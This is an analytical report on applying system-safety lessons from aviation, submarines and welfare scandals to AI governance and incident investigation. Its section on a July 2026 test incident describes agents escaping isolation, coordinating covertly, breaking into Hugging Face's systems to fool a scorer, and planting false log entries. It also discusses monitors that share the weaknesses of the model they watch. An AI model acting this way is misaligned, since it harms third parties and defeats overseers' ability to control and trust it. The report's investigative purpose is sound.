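The research the NTSB cites dates from 1982 to 2010 and includes studies of simulated industrial monitoring, air traffic control and aviation crashes, in which people watched machines carry out fairly well-defined tasks. It therefore applies more directly to a test driver than to someone judging a chatbot's legal advice. A person reading written answers may stay more alert than one watching an empty road, but a fluent wrong answer may also be harder to spot than a car drifting out of its lane.

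### The moral crumple zone

The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish uses the phrase "moral crumple zone" for the person nearest an automated system who takes the blame when it fails, despite having had little control over it. Blaming that person helps protect the technology and its maker, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside.

Kroll and colleagues apply the idea to Tempe, where prosecutors charged the operator with negligent homicide. They also discuss Elish's account of the crash of Air France flight 447, which investigators blamed on the pilots. Elish attributes the crash mainly to the interaction between the pilots and the automation, which no certificate covers. The autopilot had not malfunctioned in any way that its certification recognised, so the pilots were the only part of the system left to blame.

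Human oversight can create the same situation on purpose. If a medical chatbot recommends two drugs that are dangerous together, the hospital can blame the nurse whose job was to catch the mistake. Kroll and colleagues argue that a company which leaves such decisions to the professional judgement of staff often avoids asking whether the tool suits the work. Early factory owners similarly blamed injuries on workers misusing the machines. Designers eventually built guards that an operator had to put in place before the machine would run.

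One way to tell whether a reviewer is there to prevent harm or to take the blame is to look at how the organisation responded to her objections. If a caseworker asked for more time, or reported that the software kept flagging the same honest families, and her office changed nothing, then her signature mainly protects the office from blame.

### Six failures of organisations

Operators work within a schedule, a budget and rules that other people set. Kroll and colleagues group those people's mistakes into six "unlearned lessons", each with examples from past disasters and a counterpart in AI.

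| Failure | In past disasters | In AI |
|---|---|---|
| Poor risk perception | At Challenger, the organisation lost sight of the temperatures at which launching was safe | Developers treat benchmark scores as proof of safety |
| Bad incentives | Business pressure at Boeing suppressed safety work on the 737 MAX | Companies reward releases and growth, and safety reviewers cannot veto a launch |
| Permanent rush | Soviet leaders demanded faster construction of nuclear plants before Chernobyl | Talk of an "AI race", with unfinished products that others come to depend on |
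| No bad news | Silicon Valley Bank changed its risk model after a worrying result | Managers sideline research on harms, or send it through lawyers and publicists |
| Taking safe components for a safe system | Chernobyl's parts interacted in ways its designers had not foreseen | Developers leave safety to filters and to models that check other models |
| Passing responsibility down | Uber's operator and the pilots of flight 447 took much of the blame | A "human in the loop" shifts liability to users and contractors |

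Before some of these failures, people had recognised the danger. Silicon Valley Bank's own risk department found in a stress test that a rise in interest rates would hurt the bank's bond holdings, and responded by changing the model's assumptions. About two and a half years later, after rates had risen, the bank sold bonds at a loss and depositors rushed to withdraw their money. Before Challenger's launch in 1986, a few engineers warned repeatedly that cold weather raised the risk of a rocket failure, but pressure at NASA and its contractor kept the warnings from stopping the launch. Diane Vaughan's study of that decision introduced the phrase "normalisation of deviance" for the way people come to accept a fault that has not yet hurt anyone.

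Failures can also occur when nobody has suppressed a warning. One American algorithm selected patients for extra care by using their past medical costs to measure how ill they were. Because of inequalities in the health system, Black patients had lower costs than white patients with equivalent conditions, so the algorithm underestimated Black patients' needs. Its developers had worried about bias but did not notice this problem.

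According to Dobbe, competition drove Boeing to fit new engines to an old design and to bypass checks on how they would affect the autopilot. He finds the case telling because it happened in an industry known for its safety culture.

Kroll and colleagues started from disasters and looked for what had gone wrong, so they cannot show how often organisations rush or discourage bad news without a disaster following. This weakens their list as an explanation of disasters, and they do not address the problem. They say these conditions are widespread in information technology, which makes them poor predictors of which company will fail next. The six categories also overlap, since Chernobyl illustrates three of them. The list is more useful as a guide to where an investigator or a worried employee should look.

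### Why nobody can install a safety culture

Kroll and colleagues warn against concluding that, if organisations cause accidents, managers should acquire a better culture. They draw on the sociologist Susan Silbey, who observed that engineers often treat culture like an operating system they can install. A culture grows out of an organisation's history, habits and distribution of power. It affects whether a junior pilot feels able to override a senior one, but no memo or training day can produce that confidence while managers still punish people for delays.

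A project full of enthusiasts needs someone to imagine the worst, and Kroll and colleagues recommend involving such people. But they cite experiments on group decisions in which a devil's advocate had limited effect when the dissent was not authentic or when colleagues took it for a formality. These experiments studied small teams, so they don't measure what a critic could achieve inside a large company, but they suggest that a developer should not count appointing an official critic as a safeguard in itself.

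The engineers who warned about Challenger were sincere, but the launch went ahead. Kroll and colleagues say that dissenters also need protection from retaliation, access to information and real influence over decisions. They think it matters most that the organisation has agreed beforehand which kinds of concern will stop the work. Google's engineers use such commitments to keep online services running. Without one, a critic has to win the argument again each time, usually in the week before a launch.

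Managers can also set aside an hour for a "premortem", in which a team imagines that its project has already failed and each member suggests why. This lets people voice doubts they would otherwise keep to themselves. But people cannot voice doubts that have not occurred to them, so Kroll and colleagues favour diverse teams. They point out that pulse oximeters, which measure oxygen in the blood, were much less accurate on darker skin for years before American regulators issued a formal alert in 2021. They concede that research on diversity and on people's freedom to speak up has measured productivity and profit more often than safety.

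### Just culture

Employees rarely volunteer mistakes that could get them fired. At Tempe, Uber encouraged operators to report their own violations and their colleagues', but its policy was to dismiss anyone who used a phone at the wheel. Supervisors usually checked the camera footage only after someone had reported a possible violation, so the company relied on reports that its staff had good reason not to make. Nobody had ever reported the operator in the fatal crash. Between April 2017 and February 2018, the company caught 18 operators using phones, retrained nine and dismissed nine.

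The "just culture" that Dobbe recommends as a remedy comes from Sidney Dekker, a safety researcher who has also worked as a pilot. Dekker doesn't ask managers to overlook everything. Dobbe summarises his advice as three steps:

1. Design a process for handling accidents and apparently risky acts. Keep it separate from performance reviews, make clear how people will reach a judgement, and allow appeals.
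2. Decide who takes part in it. They should be impartial, come from across the organisation, and include people who know how the work is really done.
3. Decide who gets to make that choice, so that managers do not simply impose a panel that staff distrust.

The first two steps depend on the third. Suppose the caseworker in the welfare office stops an honest family's payments. A panel of managers would probably see that she ignored a line in the file, but it might take another caseworker on the panel to know that she had 2.4 minutes to read it. Dekker argues that people's sense of justice depends less on whose account the organisation accepts than on how openly it decides between accounts.

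### Liability and punishment

Blame also has uses, since the threat of punishment deters recklessness and legal damages compensate victims. If every accident is blamed on "the system", executives who ignored a warning may escape responsibility, as may a nurse who missed one. Dobbe acknowledges that people sometimes misread system safety as a way to shift accountability from humans to systems, but says it has produced better ways to structure individual responsibility.

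Aviation responded by separating learning from punishment. The NTSB's job is to find causes and recommend changes, and American law bars the use of its accident reports as evidence in civil suits for damages. Victims can still sue, and prosecutors can still bring criminal charges, as they did after Tempe. Aviation and medicine run protected schemes in which staff can report hazards, and medicine has also moved towards treating errors as faults in the system of care. These arrangements make honesty less risky for individuals, but they do little about a board that knows of a hazard and fails to act. Kroll and colleagues want regulation or other outside pressure to penalise companies for ignoring hazards they have documented.

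Liability can supply some of that pressure. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025), in *Catastrophic Liability*, cite a 1932 American case in which a tugboat without a working radio receiver fell below the required standard of care, even though going without one was common practice. A receiver was cheap compared with the cargo lost. By the same reasoning, they argue, a court could find an AI developer negligent for ignoring a voluntary safety standard, even if its competitors ignored it too. They also point to nuclear power, where operators with inadequate security are liable for harm caused by intruders. A 1957 American law caps the nuclear industry's liability, but Kierans and colleagues note that it does not limit the harm itself.

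They expect thorough safety records to reduce a responsible developer's liability. That is plausible if the developer acts on what it records. If it doesn't, a claimant could use its hazard analysis as dated evidence that it knew about the dangers. A cautious legal department might therefore prefer that the company not write one. Dekker similarly worries that organisations will spend money on legal protection instead of learning.

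The conflict is real but narrower than the slogan about blame suggests. It is sharpest when engineers and courts must use the same document, and when courts blame the person closest to the accident. A regime could protect what staff disclose, still require the company to keep its hazard analysis, and hold liable whoever had the power to remove the hazard. At Tempe, liability would then have extended to the people who removed the second operator and disabled the car's automatic emergency braking.

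### SUBSAFE and the evidence of the submarines

The US Navy's submarine safety programme, SUBSAFE, combines personal accountability with blame-free inquiry, and Leveson presents it as a model in a chapter of *Engineering a Safer World*. The Navy created it after the nuclear submarine Thresher sank on 10 April 1963 with 129 people aboard. The court of inquiry concluded that a pipe joint had failed and flooded the engine room. Investigators then asked why the Navy had let the vessel sail. During its last overhaul, a shipyard had been told to test such joints only if this caused no delay. It tested 145 of about 3,000 and found 14% of those tested to be substandard. At that rate, more than 400 joints on the submarine could have been substandard.

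SUBSAFE began 54 days after the sinking. It covers only keeping the hull watertight and maintaining the systems that let a submarine recover from flooding. Its central idea is a separation of powers among three groups. Programme managers are responsible for cost and schedule, but may choose only from designs that an independent technical authority has approved. A third group, responsible for safety and quality, can challenge both. The rules still apply when a manager complains that they will delay a submarine.

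Everyone is answerable for a defined task, and workers sign for what they have done. The Navy certifies nothing without evidence that others can verify, which usually rules out calculated probabilities, and it does not accept them. Audits are meant to make the submarines safer, not to judge individuals, so the Navy can learn from them without finding anyone guilty. An audit team has 20 to 30 members, about four-fifths of them from other sites in the programme, and the audited site helps to make sure the findings are correct. In 1986 the Navy decided that it had grown complacent, because it was auditing individual vessels but not the offices above them. Since then it has audited every level, including its own headquarters.

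Leveson writes that the Navy lost 15 submarines outside combat between 1915 and 1963, about one every three years, and that no SUBSAFE-certified submarine has been lost since. This excludes the USS Scorpion, which sank in May 1968 and which Leveson's chapter describes as not certified. To return Scorpion to service sooner, the Navy had shortened its overhaul, deferred the required SUBSAFE inspections and left out design changes that followed the loss of Thresher. The MIT Energy Initiative's *Risk Management in the Oil and Gas Industry* omits Scorpion and says no American submarine has been lost since the programme began. Kroll and colleagues cite Leveson's book but call Scorpion the only "covered ship" lost in an accident.

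Both descriptions are defensible because the programme's requirements applied to Scorpion but the Navy postponed them. The cause of the loss matters more, because Leveson reports that it was most likely one of the submarine's own torpedoes exploding inside it, and SUBSAFE does not cover weapons. If so, the missed inspections may have made no difference, and Scorpion is weak evidence both for the programme and for the "permanent rush" under which Kroll and colleagues list it. It does show that the Navy could set aside its own safety rules under Cold War pressure, which a count of certified submarines would not capture.

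The record is still impressive. At the old average rate, the Navy would have lost about 15 more submarines by 2010, when Leveson's count ends. That comparison favours the programme, because only two of the 15 losses behind the average came after 1949. At the later rate of one every seven years, the Navy would have lost about seven, and it lost one, counting Scorpion. If the later rate had continued, there would be only about a one in a hundred chance of so few losses. But submarines, training and materials also changed over those decades, and the earlier losses include accidents of every kind, whereas SUBSAFE deals with flooding, so the record doesn't show how much of the improvement is due to the programme.

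SUBSAFE can show that such an organisation is possible and can last. It involves about 40,000 people, many of them at private contractors, and Leveson believes that most of it would work in commercial companies. An AI developer could copy the separation of powers now by letting product managers choose only among releases that an independent technical group has approved. The evidence rule would be harder to copy because AI developers often have no agreed test for whether a model is safe to release, whereas a shipyard can test whether a pipe joint is sound. The Navy is also its own customer and can wait for a submarine.

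## Audits, incident reporting and investigation

A hazard analysis describes a system as it was when the analysts finished, and systems tend to drift toward higher risk afterwards. The fifth recommendation, which Dobbe takes from Leveson, is therefore to keep checking systems in use with audits, incident reports and investigations. All three test the assumptions behind the original analysis. In the invented hospital, for example, the analysis assumes that nurses will catch 90% of the urgent patients whom the triage tool misses.

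An *audit* can test that assumption before anyone is harmed. Auditors compare records, interviews and the results of their own trials with what the hospital claims, then give a named manager a list of gaps to close. They might add simulated urgent cases to the routine queue and find that the nurses now catch only 70%, which would mean that 30 urgent patients a year are left in the wrong queue instead of 10. However, an audit covers only what the auditors chose to check on the days they visited.

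A *reporting system* collects reports from people who notice problems at work. Many of the most useful reports concern near misses, in which a hazard arose but no loss followed. For example, a nurse might report that an urgent patient waited two hours in the routine queue but recovered. One such report is weak evidence, but if 20 hospitals using the same tool send in similar reports, the system's operators can warn the other hospitals that use it and ask the supplier to look for a fault.

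An *investigation* follows a loss or a serious near miss. Investigators collect logs, equipment and testimony, work out how it happened, and make recommendations to whoever could have prevented it. An investigation is more thorough than an audit or an incident report, but it is slow and usually starts after somebody has been hurt.

### How aviation learns from its mistakes

On 1 December 1974, a TWA crew approaching Dulles airport near Washington misunderstood its clearance, descended too early and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the same mountain. The crew told United, which warned its own pilots, but there was no channel for warning TWA's.

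The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, set up a reporting programme the following year. Pilots had little reason to report their own mistakes to an agency that could suspend them, so in 1976 NASA took over as a neutral party. NASA still runs the Aviation Safety Reporting System, and the FAA pays for it. Pilots, controllers, mechanics and cabin crew send in reports. NASA's analysts remove the names, add the reports to a public database, and send out an alert when one reveals a hazard.

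The FAA's own rules bar it from using safety reports filed with NASA to punish anyone, except where they concern accidents or crimes. Pilots also have an incentive to report, because a pilot who breaks a rule by mistake can avoid a fine or suspension by filing within ten days, provided the FAA has not found another violation in the previous five years. But nobody is legally required to respond to the alerts NASA issues.

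The NTSB, which is independent of the FAA, investigates crashes. *Beyond Training* (2026) treats this separation of airlines, regulators and investigators as essential, because without it operators tend to suppress incident reports or regulators politicise them. Manufacturers and airlines lend experts on the equipment to the NTSB, but the board writes its own analysis. It cannot order anyone to act on its findings. Private companies don't have to reply to its recommendations, but the Secretary of Transportation must reply in writing within 90 days to each one addressed to the department, and must give reasons for any refusal.

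A recent crash investigation shows both the value of an independent investigator and the limits of its power. On 29 January 2025, an airliner and an Army helicopter collided near Washington, killing 67 people. The NTSB attributed the collision partly to a helicopter route too close to a runway, an overloaded control tower, and the Army's failure to tell its pilots about instrument errors, according to the Eno Center for Transportation's *NTSB Chair Testifies Before Senate Commerce Committee on DCA Crash Investigation*. The board also blamed the FAA for failing to review its data and to act on earlier advice to move helicopters away from the airport, according to Free Malaysia Today's *US lawmakers propose comprehensive aviation safety bill after fatal crash* (2026). The FAA might have been less blunt about its own failures if it had run the investigation itself.

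The NTSB (2026) told Congress that the final report contained 74 findings and 50 recommendations. One recommendation concerned equipment that shows pilots the aircraft around them, which the board had been urging since 2008. In February 2026 its chair was still objecting to a House bill that did not plainly require the equipment (WTOP News, *NTSB chair slams House aviation bill as ‘watered-down’ after 67 deaths*, 2026). By late March the board was thanking the same lawmakers for accepting its help with a revised text.

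### Macrae's tin kickers

In *From Blade Runners to Tin Kickers* (2021), Carl Macrae, a professor at Nottingham University Business School, argues that those who govern AI should copy the "tin kickers", the crash investigators who pick through the wreckage of aircraft.

A blade runner looks for one culprit, punishes it for breaking a fixed standard, and works in secret. Macrae sees the same instincts when companies blame an operator for the failure of a complex AI system. A tin kicker studies everything from the technology to the regulator and assigns no liability. The tin kicker asks why people's behaviour made sense to them at the time, as well as whether they followed the rules. Everyone with a stake takes part, but the investigators control the conclusions.

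Macrae's short essay argues from aviation's long experience but does not try to separate the effect of investigations from that of better engines or training. His examples from AI are discouraging. Tesla did not acknowledge the NTSB's recommendations after the 2016 crash near Williston, and Uber gave itself up to five years to build a safety management system for its test cars. Macrae takes these examples as a reason to start early.

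The analogy with crash investigation also fits some AI harms better than others. A plane crash is sudden, and everyone agrees that it happened. The Dutch childcare benefits scandal consisted of thousands of separate decisions that each looked like routine administration. Somebody had to connect those cases before there was anything to investigate, so an AI equivalent of a crash investigator would depend on a working incident reporting system.

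### An attack that began in a test

The most serious test of these ideas so far came in July 2026, when OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, was measuring how well its models could hack. Between 11 and 13 July, the agents it was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another and from the internet, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 joined the attack. These figures come from *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and the safety research group Redwood Research. They concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test's automated scorer worked so that they could fool it.

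Someone looking for a root cause could stop at a flaw in a piece of supporting software, but OpenAI had already tried a remedy for such a flaw. According to OpenAI's technical report, staff found on 5 July that agents in an earlier test had taken control of that software. Staff took the software offline, blocked the route the agents had used, told the supplier about the flaw, and resumed testing on 7 July. By the next day, agents had found another way out. Similarly, when AECL corrected one error in the Therac-25, another remained.

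Leveson developed a method called CAST (Causal Analysis based on System Theory) for system-safety investigations, which treat the software flaw as one finding among several. Investigators look for safety constraints that were missing or unenforced. At each level of the control structure, they can ask which of the four conditions of control was missing: goal, power to act, observation or model. For the July attack, they might ask the following questions.

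| Level | Questions | What the two reports establish |
|---|---|---|
| Agents | What were they trying to achieve, and what did they believe? | Many had tasks that were impossible by mistake. They wrongly believed that the scorer would reject an answer obtained by cheating |
| Test environment | What kept the agents apart and offline, and who checked that it still did? | Agents were leaving each other messages by mid-May and had reached the internet by 26 May |
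| Staff on call | What could they see, and what could they stop? | An alert on 27 June led them to the agents' activity. They advised that nobody needed to stop the test |
| Managers | Who heard about the warnings, and who decided to resume? | The leaders responsible for incident response did not grasp in early July that the agents' messages mattered |
| Executives and board | Which deadlines, budgets and priorities shaped those decisions? | OpenAI is reviewing its processes separately |
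| Outside bodies | Who beyond the company would learn of a near miss, and could they call a halt? | OpenAI told the supplier about the software flaw on 6 July, and told Hugging Face of its agents' role on 20 July |

The agents' false belief about the scorer is a standard example of a process model that doesn't match the process. METR understands that OpenAI never built the check the agents feared. If so, the agents could have cheated without attacking anyone. There was also a feedback loop like the one in predictive policing. The research model behind most of the attack had trained during the weeks when agents could already message one another and get online, so it may have learned the habit then.

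Repairing the software solves only part of this. The answers about staff and managers lead to different remedies, such as a rule about which behaviour stops a test and a named person who can enforce it. OpenAI has since announced both kinds of measure. It also concluded that "it is not enough to establish security guarantees and invariants once", and plans regular automated checks of whether its controls still work. This is very close to Leveson's argument for auditing assumptions.

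### Two reports on one attack

OpenAI published its report on 26 August, and METR and Redwood published theirs the same day. OpenAI's report was 37 pages long and METR and Redwood's was 91, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

| | OpenAI | METR and Redwood |
|---|---|---|
| Investigators | Its own staff, with outside lawyers and advisers including the security firm CrowdStrike | Two people from METR and one from Redwood |
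| Access | Its own systems, records and employees | Six days at OpenAI's offices, about 1,300 records of agents' work, over 70,000 messages and files, and conversations with nine researchers |
| Scope | The attack, the warnings since spring, and the agents' attack on OpenAI itself | Seven agreed questions, mostly about the agents' behaviour from 7 to 13 July |
| Findings on organisation | How warnings inside the company failed to bring a halt | How the agents divided up their work |
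| Control of the text | OpenAI | The investigators, but OpenAI could remove non-public information |

METR and Redwood's findings support the view that safety is a property of the whole system. One agent assigned tasks to hundreds of others, which often delegated parts of those tasks. Some agents risked failing their own task to gather information for the rest. Together they reached milestones that none could have reached alone, so testing a single agent would not have revealed what the group could do.

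The outside investigators' agreement with OpenAI ruled out the questions a crash investigator would ask about the company: how well its safeguards worked, how far the break-in went, how it conducted its own inquiry, and whether its planned remedies were adequate. Greenblatt (2026), the Redwood member of the team, notes in a summary under the same title that they also did not see OpenAI's report before publication. The only people who examined the organisation were therefore its own employees. Their report was still fairly frank, and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) drew its list of missed warnings from it.

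The two groups also depended on OpenAI's goodwill. On their first two visits they worked with about 285 records, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After they pointed out this limitation, OpenAI invited them back and supplied nearly 1,200 records from a broader search, which led them to expand and revise their report. METR took no payment, apart from free use of OpenAI's models for the analysis, and wrote that OpenAI had removed nothing important without a note in the text. But it acknowledged that its wish not to deter other companies from inviting outsiders in had influenced some judgements in the drafting, though it stands by its conclusions. The NTSB has less reason for this concern because it doesn't need an airline's invitation to investigate.

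The records were also too long for the investigators to read in full. Many ran to millions of tokens, the word fragments that language models process. At one million tokens each, a person reading 250 words a minute would need about 50 hours per record, or more than 30 working years for all 1,300. The investigators therefore left much of the reading to AI assistants running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. Greenblatt estimated that this model accounted for roughly 5% of the activity. METR found that the assistants made errors and tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents they were studying, and it could not rule out that the assistants had lied. A monitor that is a copy of the model it monitors has a similar problem, because the two share weaknesses.

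### Late discovery and late disclosure

OpenAI disclosed the July attack publicly on 21 July, a day after linking it to its own agents. The much longer delay came earlier, as an internal team had seen agents messaging one another and getting onto the internet around 26 May, more than six weeks before the break-in. Hugging Face announced on 16 July that it had been attacked, and OpenAI contacted it the next day as a worried customer. OpenAI realised its own role only after a separate alert on 19 July. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, highlights that when OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen credentials, it learned that Hugging Face had already done so while responding to the attack.

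A deadline that starts when a company discovers a serious incident would have made little difference here, because OpenAI would have met any reasonable one. A duty to report near misses might have helped, if only because someone would have had to decide in May whether the agents' behaviour counted as one.

In other cases more time passed between the event and its disclosure. At the end of July, Anthropic reported that some of its models had also caused security breaches, and CFO Dive describes the calls for congressional hearings that followed. Anadolu Agency reported that the breaches affected three organisations, in tests going back to April. SC Media's *New bill proposes federal board to investigate AI-driven cyberattacks* reports that OpenAI confirmed its agents also got into a statistics portal used by Australia's social services agency. The breach happened in June, but the Australian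 government did not learn of it until September. An agency cannot check its records for damage or warn others with similar portals until it knows about a breach.

Meta and Google each had an incident in tests run by the same contractor, and the two became public about six weeks apart. A shared reporting system would be most useful in a case like this. Whoever received the first report could have asked the contractor to check its other clients' tests for the same fault. Nobody could do the equivalent for TWA in 1974. Whether this would have prevented a second incident depends on when each one happened, which can't be determined from the publication dates.

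Companies could also have learned what to look for from shared reports. Researchers at OpenAI told METR that the models involved had tended to set up unauthorised message boards since at least May. METR adds that other companies' agents have done the same. A short, anonymous notice in late May could have prompted every developer to search its own test systems. It would probably have helped OpenAI less, since OpenAI already had the information but did not get it to the people who needed it.

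### Proposals for an AI investigation body

Critics cited by SC Media argue that AI companies have too much control over inquiries into their own incidents. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior* wanted outside investigators to have the same access and editorial independence as the NTSB, by law if companies would not agree. European law already requires providers to investigate serious incidents, but *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) points out that it does not specifically require providers of AI systems to report what they find.

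Two American bills would create a permanent body. Senator Edward Markey's Cybersecurity and AI Board of Investigations would have five members, appointed by the president and confirmed by the Senate. According to ExecutiveGov's *Cybersecurity Bill Seeks Independent Cyber Incident Probe*, the board could compel companies to hand over evidence, would publish its findings, and would run a voluntary, anonymous system for reporting near misses. It could also examine failures of regulation, as the NTSB did after the Washington collision.

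Two members of the House introduced the rival proposal, the ROOT CAUSE Act, on 18 November 2026. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *US Lawmakers Propose CISA Board to Review Major Cyber Incidents*, its board would sit inside the government's cybersecurity agency, would need a majority vote to open an inquiry, and could neither enforce rules nor assign liability. The Act's name suggests a search for a root cause, which Leveson warns against, although nothing in the outline stops investigators from asking wider questions. The board's location is a more serious weakness, because the board would be judging its own agency if it reviewed an incident that the agency had mishandled.

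Both boards would concentrate on cyber incidents. They could suit investigations of another attack like the one in July, but an algorithm that wrongly cut off thousands of families' benefits would probably fall outside their remit. Both bills will lapse unless they pass before the new Congress meets in January. Democrats won both houses in November, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), so Markey, a Democrat, could then reintroduce his bill in a chamber his party controls.

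### What makes AI harder

Voluntary reporting systems miss a lot. *A five-layer framework for AI governance* (2025) lists the known gaps in AI incident reporting, including the lack of common definitions and formats and weak incentives to disclose. The Federation of American Scientists considers the existing public databases better suited to public accountability than to government use. Aviation's system is also voluntary, so it can't be used to calculate an accident rate. A rise in reports may mean that flying has become more dangerous or that people are reporting more openly. This is less of a problem when the aim is to find hazards rather than count them.

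Fear of legal consequences is harder to remove in AI than in aviation. Pilots have a reason to report because the FAA has detailed rules and will waive a penalty for those who do. AI developers have had fewer rules to break, so a regulator has fewer penalties to waive. Aviation's protection also excludes crimes, and it would be a crime for a person to break into another company's computers deliberately. *Beyond Training* discusses the work of Chatzipanagiotis, a scholar who wants the European Union to separate incident reports from liability and set up independent investigators.

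Developers also want to keep some information confidential. METR's private report to OpenAI quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning, but OpenAI allowed METR to publish only 30 word for word, citing intellectual property. An investigator's level of access can change the conclusion. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) gives a worked example in which a model's supplier, the company using it and an outside regulator have different levels of access, which support different accounts of the same incident. A partial remedy is to settle in advance what companies must keep and hand over. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) proposes activity logs, system documentation and access, and information about the tools the agent used.

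Keeping logs is not enough if agents can falsify them, a problem crash investigators do not face with an aircraft's flight recorder. About 7% of the records that METR and Redwood examined contained false entries that agents had planted on purpose. The false entries they found were all small experiments and easy to spot, but METR and Redwood could not rule out better forgeries.

There is also no agreed definition of an AI near miss. Aviation can often define one by a measurement, such as two aircraft passing closer than the rules allow. For AI, even what counts as an ordinary incident is unsettled. One bill before Congress would cover only incidents outside "structured testing" (Broadband Breakfast, *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill*, 2026), although the July attack began inside a test. OpenAI found that its agents' behaviour did not fit neatly into its existing categories of safety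 or security incident, which may help explain why early signs did not reach the right people.

A workable starting point from system safety is to count a near miss whenever a system enters a hazardous state and no loss follows. If a developer had written down the constraint that test agents must stay off the internet, the events of 26 May would clearly have qualified. The definition works only where somebody has stated the constraints, and it could produce more reports than anyone can read. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in the July test, so if only one in 1,000 broke a constraint, that test alone would generate dozens of reports. OpenAI now plans to rank such behaviour by severity and escalate the worst, including attempts to get around boundaries and unauthorised coordination between agents. Reports from different companies would be comparable only if developers used the same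 severity thresholds and an outside party checked that they applied them.

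## A role for the people affected

The last of the six recommendations is to give the people an AI system harms a role in keeping it safe, even if they never use it themselves. They can report that it has gone wrong, just as staff can. Dobbe points to medicine, where successful healthcare systems have made patient safety their central concern. He wants vulnerable people to have "a seat at the table" in decisions about a system's design and the control structure around it.

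A role for the people affected could mean anything from a comment box to a veto. The proposals are easier to judge when divided into four roles, each drawing on something experts lack.

### What affected people can add

The hypothetical welfare office that checks claims for fraud can illustrate all four roles.

*Deciding what counts as a loss* comes before any analysis. The office's managers will think of fraud, cost and delay. A claimant knows that a payment three weeks late can mean missed rent and a loan at very high interest, which no study of the software would reveal. Weighing a late payment against an undetected fraud is also a question of values, and safety engineers have no special authority on such questions.

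People affected by a system can *help to map it* because they know from experience how it works in practice. A written procedure may allow claimants to correct an error by phoning the office, but someone who has tried may know that the person who answers cannot change the record. An analyst working only from documents would include a feedback channel that doesn't exist.

*Reporting harm during use* matters because the office rarely sees what happens after its decision. When it stops an honest family's payments, its records show only a closed case. Dobbe recommends auditing every level of the control structure, including the people affected, without punishing anyone for what the audits reveal.

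Contesting a decision goes further than reporting, because someone then has to re-examine the case and may have to reverse the result. The claimant can also supply a missing fact, for example that the second income on file belongs to a lodger. In control terms, a right to contest gives the claimant some power to act, whereas a report helps the office observe problems.

### The childcare benefits scandal

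The Dutch childcare benefits scandal, which brought down the government, shows what can happen when affected people have little influence in any of these roles. Between 2004 and 2019, the tax office stopped the benefits of parents it wrongly accused of fraud and ordered them to repay everything they had received, sometimes over minor mistakes, according to Dutch News' *Childcare benefit report slams failings which ruined lives* (2024). Marriages broke up and families lost their homes. Dutch News reported that social workers had removed more than 1,600 children from affected families. A report led by Mariëtte Hamer put the number at 3,532 or more, according to NL Times' *Dutch child benefits scandal led to thousands of forced family separations*.

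In 2013 the tax office adopted a "risk classification model" with self-learning elements, which picked out applicants supposedly more likely to make errors or commit fraud. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) describes how officials suspended the benefits of the parents it selected and investigated them. The harsh repayment demands had begun years earlier, so the model cannot have caused the whole scandal, and correcting it alone would have left those demands in place.

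The table sets Dobbe's diagnosis, based on the four conditions of control, beside what families, or people close to them, could have contributed.

| Condition | In the childcare benefits system | What affected people could have added |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Detect fraud, with no constraint against accusing an honest family | A wrongful accusation belongs on the list of losses |
| Power to act | The model informed decisions to stop payments and investigate | A way to suspend repayment while somebody re-examined the case |
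| Observation | Illegitimate inputs, including second nationality | Reports of who was losing benefits, and evidence that accusations were false |
| Model | Nothing represented what a false accusation does to a household | The path from a repayment demand to debt and the loss of a home |

Some people outside the tax office noticed a pattern. Half the parents at a daycare centre in Almere had lost their allowances, almost all of them people of foreign origin, according to NL Times. At the end of 2016, a childminder agency in Eindhoven saw that a tax official had listed parents' second nationality in a spreadsheet. When the Dutch data protection authority asked about this in 2017, the tax office denied registering second nationality. In July 2020 the authority concluded that the tax office had unlawfully discriminated against people with two nationalities (Associated Press, 2020). The authority's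 chairman, Aleid Wolfsen, said the tax office had misled his investigators several times.

A single family could hardly have seen that the tax office was selecting parents of foreign descent more often than others. When the office accused Martine van Bruggen of fraud, she assumed that the cause was "a bug in the system", according to Global Times' *Victims of Dutch child-care benefits scandal struggle to move on* (2022). A decade later she was one of 55 parents who had filed a complaint of racial discrimination. Figures published by Equinet, a network of European equality bodies, show that in 2014 the odds that the risk classification would select a parent of foreign descent were 8.39 times the odds for other parents. If it had selected 2 in every 100 other parents, it would have selected about 15 in every 100 parents of foreign descent. The gap was smaller across all the tax office's checks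 combined, where parents of foreign descent were on average up to twice as likely to be selected.

Affected people therefore need a way to combine what they know, as the daycare centre did for its parents, and somebody obliged to act on it. The warnings from Almere and Eindhoven concerned an office that could deny them, and more than two years passed between the regulator's question and its finding.

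SyRI (System Risk Indication) was a separate Dutch system from the tax office's risk classification model, although accounts of the scandal often mention both. The government used SyRI to build risk profiles for several kinds of fraud, including benefit and tax fraud. In 2020 the District Court of The Hague struck down SyRI and the legislation behind it for violating the European Convention on Human Rights. The court found that the legislation did not specify which objective facts could justify concluding that somebody posed a higher risk. People can't effectively contest a suspicion if they aren't told what it is based on.

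### Eight people and a welfare tool

*Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (de Troya, Enbergs and colleagues, August 2026) describes an attempt to bring outsiders into a system safety analysis. Dobbe is one of the four researchers, all at Delft. They studied Avola, a tool that caseworkers in a Dutch city consult when deciding who is eligible for welfare. A contractor turned the written eligibility rules into software, which does not learn from data. Legal experts checked the result, and a caseworker makes the final decision. The city lists Avola as high risk in its public register of algorithms.

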